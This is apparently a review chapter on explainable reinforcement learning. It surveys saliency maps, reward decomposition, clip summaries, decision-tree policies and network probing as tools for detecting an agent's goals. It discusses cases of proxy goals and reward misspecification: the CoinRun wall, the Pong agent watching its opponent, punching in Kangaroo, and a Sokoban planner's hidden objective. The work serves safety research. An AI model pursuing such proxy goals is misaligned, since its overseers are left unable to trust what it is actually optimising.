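A map can reveal that an agent depends on something even when its play does not. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen in three Atari games. For some agents, the pixels encoded an expert agent's most probable move, and for others they were random. The researchers trained both kinds to copy the expert until the agents scored at least as well as people, and could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The difference was clear in the maps, which showed the agents with useful hints focusing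 on the hint pixels. Thirty-one students compared two Breakout agents, one of each kind. The share who thought the agent without useful hints had the more robust strategy rose from 35.5 to 58.1 per cent after they saw the maps.

The maps also helped the researchers investigate agents that played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents were paying attention to the corridors they had already cleared of dots, but not to the ghosts. The researchers therefore checked the reward function and found that the agent received a reward of zero when a ghost caught it.

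A map could therefore help explain the Pac-Man detour. If blurring the ghost has no effect on the agent's choice, the agent is probably not avoiding it. But if the map highlights the ghost, several explanations remain, because the formula squares the change in the network's output and so does not record which actions became more attractive. An agent that runs away from ghosts and one that chases them could have identical maps.

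### Isolating what matters for one action

A map may also highlight things that are important in the game but have little to do with the chosen move. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a chess position in which white's bishop traps black's rook and queen. Removing white's queen lowers the value of every move, so earlier methods highlight it even though it plays no part in the trap. Removing one of black's pawns makes a different bishop move more attractive, so a method that compares whole policies highlights the pawn as well.

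Their method, SARFA, tries to exclude both pieces. It first converts the values of the actions into shares that add up to 1:

P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b)

where the sum runs over all the available actions b. It then removes a feature and measures Δp, the fall in the chosen action's share. For white's queen this is close to zero, because all the values fall together. Next, SARFA sets the chosen action aside and measures how much the shares of the other actions have shifted relative to one another. This quantity, D, is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For black's pawn it is high. The saliency of the feature is

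S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp), where K = 1 / (1 + D)

so a feature scores highly only if it strongly affects the chosen action and has little effect on the balance among the others.

Maps of what the agent looks at can be useful in chess. Forty players solved 72.41 per cent of puzzles with SARFA's maps and 56.67 per cent with no map. However, the players already knew that the agent was trying to win.

SARFA is less suitable for the Pac-Man detour, because the ghost affects the choice only by making the short path worse. Suppose the detour is worth 2 and waiting is worth 0, while the short path is worth −3 with the ghost on it and 3 without. Removing the ghost cuts the detour's share from 0.88 to 0.26, so Δp is 0.62. It also makes the short path much better than waiting, which raises D to 2.7 and lowers K to 0.27. The ghost's saliency is then 0.37, about half the 0.76 it would be if K were 1, even though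 the ghost is the only reason for the detour.

### Testing claims based on saliency maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers use saliency maps. Starting from 90 papers, they found 46 claims that used the maps as evidence about an agent. In 40 of these, researchers tried to explain the agent's behaviour and not just describe what it focused on, but they gave further experimental evidence for only three of the 46. Some claims would be hard to test, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

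Atrey and colleagues recommend stating such claims in a form that an experiment could refute, naming the salient objects, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the resulting behaviour. They tested three claims using versions of two Atari games that let them change the state of the game instead of blurring its picture. If an agent has learned to respond to an object, the saliency should follow the object when it moves.

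The first claim concerned Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall so the ball bounces around behind it. Saliency maps highlight the area around the tunnel, which suggests agents have learned to aim at it. But when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern. The saliency depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

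The researchers tested the other two claims in Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The saliency map often highlighted the score display as strongly as the player's character, so the agent might have been using the score to guide its route. They froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned fewer points, by varying amounts, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The map had correctly highlighted an odd feature that the agent relied on, but it gave almost no indication of how much each change would affect the agent's play.

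Measurements did not support the last claim, which is the closest to the ghost example. While watching the maps, the researchers had the impression that enemies became more salient as they approached the player, as one would expect if the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. But over 1,000 frames there was no consistent relationship between distance and saliency, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect.

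Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring ideas about an agent but cannot explain its behaviour by themselves. Their experiments show that the maps were poor evidence that the Breakout agent aimed at tunnels or that the Amidar agent responded to nearby enemies. The experiments don't rule out either behaviour, since an agent could do either without the saliency changing as expected. The study covered only two games and one training method, but its tests are simple enough to repeat on any agent whose environment the tester can edit.

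### Splitting expected reward by source

Reward decomposition gives information about why an action appeals to an agent. If the reward is a sum of several parts, such as points for pills and penalties for being caught, the value of an action is a sum too:

Q(s, a) = Σ Qᵢ(s, a)

where Qᵢ is the reward the agent expects from source i. The agent learns each part separately and chooses the action with the highest total.

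For example, suppose a pill is worth 50 points and Pac-Man loses 200 if a ghost catches him. As before, the short path takes 5 steps, the detour takes 15 and the discount factor is 0.95. A ghost on the short path has a 20 per cent chance of catching Pac-Man, which would happen after three steps.

| Action | Pill term | Ghost term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short path | +31.0 | −34.3 | −3.3 |
| Detour | +23.2 | 0 | +23.2 |

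The separate terms show that the agent prefers the detour because the ghost term outweighs the pill term, which favours the short path. The totals alone show only the preference. This breakdown explains the choice better than a saliency map could, and it is accurate, within limits, because the agent chooses by adding these numbers.

However, like Alabdulkarim and colleagues' influence predictors, the method can show only the reward sources that the designers listed. If the agent were rewarded only for pills, a dangerous ghost would show up only as a lower pill term for the short path. A tester also cannot use the method on an ordinary finished agent.

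### A fear that came from the learning rule

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward decomposition and saliency maps on 124 people who had never taken an AI course. They built a simple strategy game in which a tank must attack one of four areas each turn. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses them when it or its friends take damage. The agent used a separate network for each of six reward sources, including damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly forts.

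Participants watched the agent make 14 decisions. Each time, they predicted what it would attack and then saw its choice. One group also saw bars showing the expected reward from each source, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions.

People who saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Seeing the bars, with or without maps, was also associated with significantly better descriptions (p = 0.012). The corresponding result for maps was not significant (p = 0.086). The explanations did not consistently improve predictions. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations made the worst predictions and the group with neither made the best, apparently because some people tried to consider too much information.

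The agent expected large penalties for harming its friends, even from many actions that attacked enemies. Eight participants noticed this "paranoia", as the researchers called it, and all eight had seen the bars. One participant thought the agent seemed "afraid of what might happen" if it faced only friendly forts. But the trained agent never appeared to attack a friend when it had another choice.

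Anderson and colleagues traced the paranoia to SARSA, the rule they had used to train the agent. SARSA adjusts the value of each action towards

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received and a′ is the action the agent actually takes in the next state s′. During training, agents make some random moves to explore, so a′ is sometimes a mistake. The learned values therefore include the cost of future mistakes. A common alternative called Q-learning uses the value of the best next action instead, which leaves these mistakes out.

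A simplified version of the game shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the agent always faces one enemy and three friends, hitting a friend costs 100 points, and 10 per cent of its moves are random. It will hit a friend on 7.5 per cent of turns, losing an average of 7.5 points per turn. With the discount factor of 0.9 used in the study, the expected future loss is

7.5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 67.5

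SARSA would therefore give an attack on the enemy a friendly-damage term of −67.5. Once training ends and the random moves stop, the agent never hits a friend, so the correct figure is zero.

A large negative term can come from the learning rule and need not reflect a goal, so the bars alone don't show that the agent cared a great deal about its friends. The term may still affect what the agent does. The participant who gave the best description thought that the agent had come to place a positive value on its own destruction, because staying alive would eventually force it to attack friends. A tester could investigate by continuing the training with fewer and fewer random moves and checking whether both the negative term and the behaviour disappear.

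### Splitting expected reward by time

Expected reward can also be split by when it will arrive. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, describe a drone that can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each or up to a treasure chest worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, going down is worth 3.52 and going up is worth 3.26. The expected rewards at each step are more informative:

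| Route | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down to the coins | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Up to the chest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 |

Both routes bring 4 points before discounting, so the drone prefers the coins only because they come sooner.

To make such forecasts, the network predicts the reward at each of the next N steps separately, and outputs one more number for all the reward after that. Training compares the first prediction with the reward that arrives. It compares each later prediction with the forecast the network makes one step later, because a reward that is three steps away now will be two steps away then.

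In Space Invaders, the agent's forecasts peaked every eight or nine steps, about as often as it could shoot an alien. In Seaquest, comparing "fire" with "do nothing" showed that waiting would delay a reward slightly but make no difference after that. Towers and colleagues also made saliency maps for individual rewards. In Breakout, the ball had the most influence on the reward expected at the next step, while the bricks mattered more for a reward 40 steps away. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) uses a language model to summarise the forecasts in words for people without a technical background.

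An existing agent needs retraining before it can make these forecasts. Towers and colleagues used the original agents as teachers, and the retrained agents scored about as well. But agents with similar scores can have different goals, so a forecast from the retrained agent is only indirect evidence about the original.

The forecasts also predict only the training reward. Suppose a CoinRun agent chooses actions by their values and has learned to associate the end wall with reward. If the tester moves the coin elsewhere, the forecast will still rise at the wall, but the agent will get no reward there. This mismatch would be strong evidence of a proxy goal, but it would never appear in the original levels.

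### Choosing which moments to show

Because a goal belongs to the whole policy and nobody can watch everything an agent does, summary methods select a few short clips. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, choose moments when the agent's decision matters most. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives their measure of a state's importance as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where the maximum and minimum run over the available actions. In the example with the ghost penalty, the junction has an importance of 23.2 − (−3.3), or 26.5. In an empty corridor, where turning the wrong way wastes only a step or two, the figure might be about 2. As the agent plays, the algorithm keeps the most important states seen so far, together with the moments around them. When it finds a more important state than the least important one in the summary, it replaces that one.

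The clips can look much the same because similar states often have similar importance. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar state in the summary and replaces that state if the new one is more important. This leaves room for less important scenes that show something different.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to summarise three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One was rewarded according to the ordinary game score, another only for eating power pills, and the third according to the ordinary score with an extra penalty of 100 for being caught by a ghost. Each summary had five clips selected from 10,000 steps of play, and some participants saw the clips with saliency maps overlaid. The researchers concluded that the summaries were more useful for recognising an agent's goals and the maps for recognising what it paid attention to.

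These agents had different rewards and behaved differently in ordinary play, but an agent with a hidden objective may look the same in ordinary play as one with the intended objective. In the original CoinRun levels, every clip that ends with the agent reaching the wall also ends with it collecting the coin, so no selection of clips from those levels can show which of the two the agent is pursuing.

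The importance score could even filter out the best evidence of a wrong goal. Suppose the recording does include a few levels in which the coin is somewhere else. HIGHLIGHTS calculates importance from the agent's own values, and an agent whose goal doesn't involve the coin will assign about the same value to collecting it as to passing it by. The coin will therefore add little to the state's importance, and HIGHLIGHTS will probably choose a scene with a dangerous jump instead of the moment when the agent ignores the coin.

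Other methods use different criteria. *I Don't Think So* (2021) notes that separate summaries can make two agents look alike if they act similarly in the states they both consider important, so it proposes showing where the agents disagree. A tester could apply this to a suspected proxy goal by training a second agent that definitely has the intended goal and looking for situations where the two act differently. Huber, Weitz and colleagues mention methods that choose the clips from which an algorithm, such as one for inverse reinforcement learning, can best reconstruct the agent's policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that aims to show how an agent would behave if the situations it meets changed after training. This last method comes closest to what a tester needs, provided the new situations include one where the rival goals lead to different behaviour.

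### Playing back similar moments

Selected clips can also explain a single decision. Towers's method starts with a large recording of an agent's past play. To explain what the agent is doing now, the method finds the most similar moment in the recording and shows what happened next. It measures similarity using the activity of a hidden layer in the agent's network. In the version he tested on users, people saw two five-second clips, taken from different parts of the recording to show more than one possible outcome.

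The method needs no list of reward sources and no retraining. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked people to name the goals of Ms. Pac-Man agents. The method's clips worked best of the four explanations tested, while people shown SARFA's maps did no better than guessing.

Towers also groups an agent's actions into "skills", recurring sequences that seem to serve a common purpose. One explanation shows an earlier example of the skill the agent is currently using. Another adds a written description and a diagram of how likely the agent is to move from one skill to another. People have to write these descriptions, and Towers acknowledges that the goals in them are human interpretations, not objectives the agent has learned. If a person labels a sequence "hunting ghosts", viewers will probably accept that as the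 agent's purpose, even if the agent was collecting pills and happened to meet a ghost.

Playing back similar moments relies on the assumption that an agent will do the same thing in situations that look alike. This is reasonable in familiar situations but can be badly wrong in the unfamiliar ones that reveal a hidden objective. If someone moves the coin in CoinRun and asks what the agent will do, the closest match in the recording will probably be an ordinary level with the coin beside the wall. The clip will show the agent running to the right and collecting the coin, while the real agent runs past the moved coin.

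## Reading the policy itself: decision trees and network internals

A person who can read an agent's policy may be able to tell what the agent will do in situations that were never recorded. Some researchers build agents whose policy is a decision tree, which picks an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. Others search an ordinary neural network for the numbers that correspond to an object, a destination or a plan.

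### An agent made of readable steps

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced SCoBots, the tree-based agents that later lost relatively little performance in Blüml and colleagues' altered Atari games. The name is short for Successive Concept Bottleneck agents, because everything the agent uses has to pass through concepts that people understand. It chooses an action in three steps:

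1. An object extractor turns the screen into a list of objects, each with its type, size, colour, and current and previous positions.
2. A relation extractor applies functions that people have written in advance, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A decision tree tests these numbers and picks the action.

A small neural network first learns to play using the objects and relations, and an algorithm called VIPER then fits a decision tree to imitate the network. Without the relations, the trees did worse in six of nine Atari games but the networks did worse in only one, because a network can compute the distance between two objects itself.

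SCoBots scored about as well as agents that learned from pixels, and a person can follow each decision a SCoBot makes. In one state of a skiing game, for example, the decision tree steers right because the horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels. A person can also delete an object or a relation and retrain the agent without it.

### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The SCoBots averaged 17.2 points and the pixel-based agents 16.4, compared with 14.6 for a person and −20.7 for random play, so the scores gave no reason to suspect a problem.

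In the state that Delfosse and colleagues examined, the decision tree chose the agent's move by comparing the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the two positions was 99.6 per cent. The opponent's paddle may even have been a more reliable guide than the ball, because the ball flickers on the screen.

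To test whether the agents depended on the opponent, the researchers used a *HackAtari* version of the game in which the opponent is invisible but still plays. Both the SCoBots and the pixel-based agents fell to about the level of random play. The pixel-based agents' saliency maps had highlighted both paddles and the ball, which looked like a sensible basis for playing Pong. The maps correctly showed that the opponent mattered, but not that the agents could hardly return a ball when the opponent was hidden.

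Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained the SCoBots again. The new agents averaged 17.5 points in ordinary Pong and could also play when the opponent was hidden. They could win without seeing it by hitting steep shots that it had trouble reaching.

### A shortcut or a wrong goal?

Delfosse and colleagues call the problem goal misalignment, meaning that an agent optimises a side-goal that matched the intended goal only in training. The hidden-opponent result does not fit this description well. In CoinRun, the agent still competently pursued a goal after the coin moved, jumping over hazards to reach the end of the level. The Pong agent plays no better than chance when its opponent is hidden, so it is not competently pursuing any other goal. This looks like a capability failure caused by a shortcut in perception.

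Someone who thinks the agent had a wrong goal could object that the test was unfair, because an agent cannot try to keep level with a paddle it cannot see. A better test is another modified version, in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. An agent with this goal should line up with the motionless paddle and stay there. Many agents do badly in this version too, but we cannot tell from their scores where they put their paddles.

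*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) provides some further evidence using INTERPRETER, a method that turns a trained network into a short Python program. The program for Pong used the opponent's vertical position in one of its six tests. The researchers replaced this with the ball's vertical position, without retraining. The edited program played as well as before in the ordinary game, and its performance no longer dropped when the opponent stood still. So the rest of the program was already suited to returning the ball, given better information about where the ball was.

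The SCoBots' successful retraining is weaker evidence, because an agent can neither pursue nor rely on an object that is hidden from it. Removing the end wall from a CoinRun agent's inputs might also change its behaviour, even if its goal had been to reach the wall.

### Kangaroo and the reward for punching

Delfosse and colleagues found a different problem in Kangaroo, where their agents tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys instead of climbing to the top to rescue the joey. The researchers say punching yields more total reward than the rescue, which would make this a case of reward misspecification.

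When the researchers added a reward for progress towards the joey, the SCoBots completed the level every time. They also earned more of the game's own points, averaging 4,050 against 2,777 for the SCoBots without the extra reward, so the latter had not found the highest-scoring way to play. But pixel-based agents in an older version of the environment averaged about 13,300, and a similarly high-scoring agent in Blüml and colleagues' tests earned nothing once the monkeys and coconuts were gone. Punching probably does earn the most points for an agent that is good at it.

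The added reward also has a weakness, because in the published code the agent receives it for moving left on some floors, right on others, and upwards, regardless of where the joey is. An agent could collect all of this reward by learning the route, so completing the level does not show that it would go to the joey if the joey were somewhere else.

The researchers had a similar difficulty with skiing, where the agent should pass between pairs of flags. They first added a reward based on the agent's distance from the flags, but it learned to stop between them, so they had to add a second reward for speed.

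Kohler and colleagues changed the agent's program instead of its reward. According to the manual for Seaquest, the player should retrieve divers, but the agent gets no reward for saving those it has collected. The researchers added one line at the top of the program that sends the submarine up when it has a diver. The share of games in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6 to 98.5 per cent. The new line overrides the learned rules when the submarine has a diver and leaves them unchanged otherwise.

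### A tree that followed the wall

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduces SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree from the start rather than fitting one to imitate a trained network. This is difficult because training usually makes many small adjustments, but the answer to a yes-or-no test can't change gradually. SYMPOL uses the strict tests when the agent acts but treats them as gradual when calculating how to adjust the tree. The critic remains an ordinary network, since only the actor has to be readable.

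*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* includes a case study of a decision tree trained on DistShift, a grid world with lava. During training, the target was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree solved the task with an average reward of 0.939, close to a network's 0.951. Each test in the tree checks whether a particular object is on a particular square near the agent. The tree followed the wall and had no rule for getting around lava.

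The agent followed the wall because its decision tree kept an empty square on the agent's left. After reading the tree, the researchers expected the agent to fail in other layouts, and it did get stuck in them. Policies that nobody could read failed in the same way. When the researchers retrained the tree on random layouts, it also learned to recognise the target and walk to it.

Getting stuck is more naturally described as a capability failure than as goal misgeneralisation, the term Marton and colleagues use, because the agent was not competently pursuing another goal. It had also trained in a single layout, so it lacked the variety that Langosco and colleagues consider necessary for robust skills.

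The case is better evidence for the value of readable policies. The researchers could see from the tree which changes would cause problems before they had tested any, whereas a tester with an unreadable policy has to guess. Guessing would have been easy here, because DistShift's designers built it to test for misgeneralisation. The advantage of a readable policy could be much larger in a richer environment.

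A complete tree can also show what an agent does not respond to. If no test in a CoinRun agent's tree depended on the coin, the agent could not be seeking it. Clips or saliency maps could never establish this, because the coin might matter in some state that nobody had looked at. A test that does depend on the coin is less conclusive, because the agent may use it to seek the coin, avoid it or work out where the wall is.

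### When the tree is a copy

These conclusions apply to the tree. If the tree is itself the agent, as with SYMPOL and the finished SCoBots, there is nothing else to explain. Often, however, people fit a tree to an existing network to understand the network, a process called distillation.

The usual procedure, called DAgger, starts with states from the network's own play and fits a tree to its actions. The tree then plays, and the network supplies the action it would have taken in each state the tree reaches. The algorithm adds these examples to the earlier ones, fits a new tree and repeats. VIPER also gives more weight to states where a bad action would lose more reward.

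A small tree may not be able to copy everything the network does. Marton and colleagues compared trained networks with trees distilled from them and with trees that SYMPOL trained directly. A tree's depth is the largest number of tests between its top and an action. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Network | Distilled tree, depth 5 | Distilled tree, depth 8 | SYMPOL tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
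| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 241 | −197 | −150 | −57 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | −191 | −1,251 | −854 | −323 |
| Crossing a gap in lava | 0.760 | 0.458 | 0.799 | 0.953 |

The distilled tree for the spacecraft crashes where the network lands, so a person reading it would be studying a different policy. SYMPOL avoids this mismatch, but its tree also lands far worse than the network. Because SYMPOL produces a new agent, it also cannot explain an existing one.

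A copy that chooses all the same actions as the original policy can still be misleading about how the original chooses them. Kohler and colleagues distilled a human expert's rule for fertilising maize into a program. The rule applies amounts of 27, 35 and 54 on days 39, 45 and 80 after planting. The program reproduced every action, but its tests compare nitrogen with quantities such as grain weight and plant biomass, which the expert's schedule does not mention. The program and the schedule agree because plants grow at a fairly predictable rate. If a crop grew unusually slowly, the program might depart from the expert's schedule and apply fertiliser on the wrong day.

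The same risk exists in Pong. Suppose a network follows the ball, but following the opponent's paddle would produce the same move in 99 of every 100 recorded states. A tree that tests only the opponent's paddle will match the network in those 99 states, and someone reading it will wrongly conclude that the network watches the opponent. The tree could not have ruled out this possibility for the pixel-based agents, which were separate networks, but the test with the hidden opponent did. A tree distilled from someone else's agent needs the same kind of check, in situations where the features that might be confused lead to different moves.

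### Missing concepts and oversized trees

A decision tree can only use the concepts it is given. Delfosse and colleagues took their objects from OCAtari, a program that reads them almost perfectly from the game's memory, which is rarely possible outside a game. They also simulated a worse extractor, which missed objects 5 per cent of the time and misjudged positions by a few pixels. Networks using its output still learned about equally well in every game except Kangaroo. This suggests that small errors in position are often tolerable, but it doesn't address things missing from the list of objects altogether.

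Kohler and colleagues give two examples of such omissions. In Seaquest, an agent cannot learn to watch its oxygen if the list leaves out the oxygen bar. In Ms. Pac-Man, an extractor may treat the walls as background, although an agent needs them to plan a route. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts do not cover mazes. Their method would therefore have trouble with the Pac-Man detour, since the straight-line distance to a pill does not show which path is shorter.

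*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) warns that giving an agent extra information adds noise and more opportunities for shortcuts. It proposes a simpler method that finds the objects and masks the rest of the image, and reports that this reduces the agent's reliance on the shortcut in Pong. But the method drops the named relations that made the SCoBots' mistake easy to see.

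The concepts people choose can also hide a wrong goal. If designers leave out colour because they consider it irrelevant, the agent cannot learn to avoid everything red, which may be an advantage. But if they distil a network that already avoids red things into a tree that uses only object types and positions, the tree may make it look as though the network avoids ghosts.

The size of the trees is also a problem. SYMPOL's trees averaged 50.5 nodes, counting both tests and final actions, while the distilled trees averaged 60.3 at depth 5 and 291.6 at depth 8. VIPER's trees can have about 1,000 nodes. A reader can follow a single decision through a tree that large by reading only the tests along one path. But this gives only a local explanation, and working out the agent's goal means understanding hundreds of paths together.

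Kohler and colleagues keep their programs short by letting each test compare two quantities, such as the heights of the paddle and the ball. Programs with up to 64 nodes matched or beat the original networks in six of eight Atari games. None matched the network in Tennis, though two 32-node programs, one for each side of the net, did better together than a single program of 64. Short programs also failed to control two of the simulated walking robots, so the agents whose policies are easiest to read may be the ones that least need explaining.

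### Finding the cheese inside a network

Reading an ordinary network avoids having to build or copy an agent. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues trained. During training, the cheese was always within a 5 by 5 region in the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes towards the corner.

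The researchers first looked for a pattern in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. A simple statistical model predicted the outcome correctly 82.4 per cent of the time from three distances between the cheese, the corner and the point where the routes separate. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby attracts the agent. Asking whether the agent's goal is the cheese or the corner is too simple, because the answer depends on the maze.

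They then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It contains 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers, called activations, that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 channels, the activations were high where the cheese was.

To test whether the agent used these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. The agent's preferred move at the decision point changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's location, but they also carry something else that affects the agent.

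The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting a single activation, out of 32,768 in that layer, to a high value. The agent then often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, they took the probability of each correct step on the direct path to a target and calculated the geometric mean:

P = (π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × … × π(aₙ | sₙ))^(1/n)

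In 13 by 13 mazes without cheese, the agent's average probability of taking the correct step towards a target was 0.647 with one channel altered and 0.695 with all 11 altered. Even at 0.695 per step, the chance of completing a ten-step path without a wrong turn is under 3 per cent. Targets near the route to the top right corner worked best. Moving the real cheese worked better than either alteration, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

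Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations. High activations at the cheese don't justify this on their own, because an agent that avoided cheese would also need to represent its location. The stronger evidence is that the agent goes wherever the researchers put the high activation. But the channels seem to record a location, and the tendency to go there must come from how later layers use it.

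These 11 channels also belong to the intended goal. The researchers found no corresponding channels for the wrong goal, the corner. They did calculate a "top-right vector" by changing the maze so that its corner was higher up and recording how the activations changed. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to do so, which means subtraction would not have removed the wrong goal. Subtracting a similar vector for cheese made the agent seek cheese less, while adding it had no effect.

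### Plans in a box-pushing game

More recent work looks for plans. In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a Sokoban agent that had no built-in search procedure or model of the game.

One study used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's activations, on an agent that pushes boxes onto targets. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever would. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Both did far better than probes given only the board. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and these routes became more accurate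 when the agent had to wait before moving.

Accurate predictions do not prove that the agent follows these routes, so Bush and colleagues altered them. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probe's direction w for a chosen move to the activations g at the relevant square:

g′ = g + w

The researchers tried to make the agent take the long route by also marking the short route as one it would never use. This worked in 90 to 99 per cent of levels when they altered the agent's own path, depending on the layer, and in 56 to 81 per cent when they altered a box's path. Random directions of similar size worked in at most 34 per cent on average. They also report evidence of planning in a small version of Pac-Man.

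Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that probes were unnecessary in a similar Sokoban network because individual channels recorded the planned moves. A high activation on a square meant that a box there would go in that channel's direction. Erasing the stored contents of these 59 "path channels" cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. Altering the channels also changed the agent's moves more reliably than altering what the probes had found. The probes, the researchers explain, had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan, a mistake that distilled trees can also make.

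They also worked out part of how the network makes its plans. It extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, while negative activations at obstacles spread back along a path and erase it. If two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the other. The researchers found the main parts of this mechanism in four other networks they had trained separately. However, 21 of the original network's 96 channels remained unexplained.

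Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a trained model that itself searches for plans that score well on an objective. They say this objective differs slightly from the training reward. The reward deducts 0.1 for every step, but the path channels do not record a plan's length. The network usually picks a shorter path because that path connects to the target first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths.

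There is strong evidence that the network plans internally. It is less clear that it explicitly represents an objective, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. Its preference for short paths comes from how it builds plans, not from comparing a value across them. Someone looking only for a stored goal would miss that preference.

Reading an agent's plan would still help someone test for a wrong goal. They could place the intended target and a suspected proxy in different parts of a level and see where the plan leads before the agent moves. In ordinary levels, where both are in the same place, the plan would be as ambiguous as the behaviour. The plan also may not determine the agent's move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a chess network in which learned priors override its look-ahead.

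Researchers using probes must also decide in advance what to look for. In a navigation task for language-model agents, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* probes for the agent's plans and its map of its surroundings. This avoids assuming a particular reward, but the researchers still had to choose to look for plans and a map.

Sparse autoencoders need less guidance. They rewrite a network's activations as a longer or shorter list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and people then try to work out what each feature means. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies one to a game-playing agent by minimising

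‖D(z) − h‖² + β‖z‖₁ + α‖G(z) − ℓ‖²

where h is the agent's internal state and z is the list of features. The first term penalises features from which D cannot reconstruct that state, and the second keeps most of them inactive. The third penalises features from which G cannot predict ℓ, the scores that the agent gives its possible actions. This should favour features that are relevant to behaviour, including some that nobody thought to look for. In Sokoban, however, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that the features from sparse autoencoders identified the agent's planned moves less accurately than the network's individual channels did.

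## Checking whether an explanation lets people name the goal

An explanation can be accurate and still leave its reader wrong about the agent's goal. Researchers can measure how often this happens by using agents whose goals they chose. They train several agents in the same game, each on a different reward function, and write a short description of each goal. Participants see a moment from one agent's play with an explanation of it, then pick the description they think fits. The researchers compare the share of correct answers with the share expected from guessing. Towers and colleagues call this test goal identification.

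Few researchers have tested whether an explanation lets people name an agent's goal. Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents, of which only 16 included a user study of any kind.

### Why a feeling of understanding is not enough

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, want researchers to measure what people can do with an explanation. Asking people whether it helped them is easier, but Gyevnar and Towers object that ratings of confidence or understanding show only what users think of an explanation, not whether it works for its purpose. The ratings may also vary with who takes part and how the researchers word each question. They recommend including a group that gets no explanation, to show how well people would do without one.

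The most common objective test asks people to predict the agent's next action. *ReShap* (2026) still uses it, asking participants to work out an agent's action from a readable version of its policy and, separately, to rate how much they trust it on a five-point scale. Predicting actions is easy to score, but an agent may take hundreds of actions to reach its goal, and someone can predict many of them without seeing their purpose. RACCER's users predicted about three quarters of the agents' actions correctly but did little better than chance at telling which agent kept costs low.

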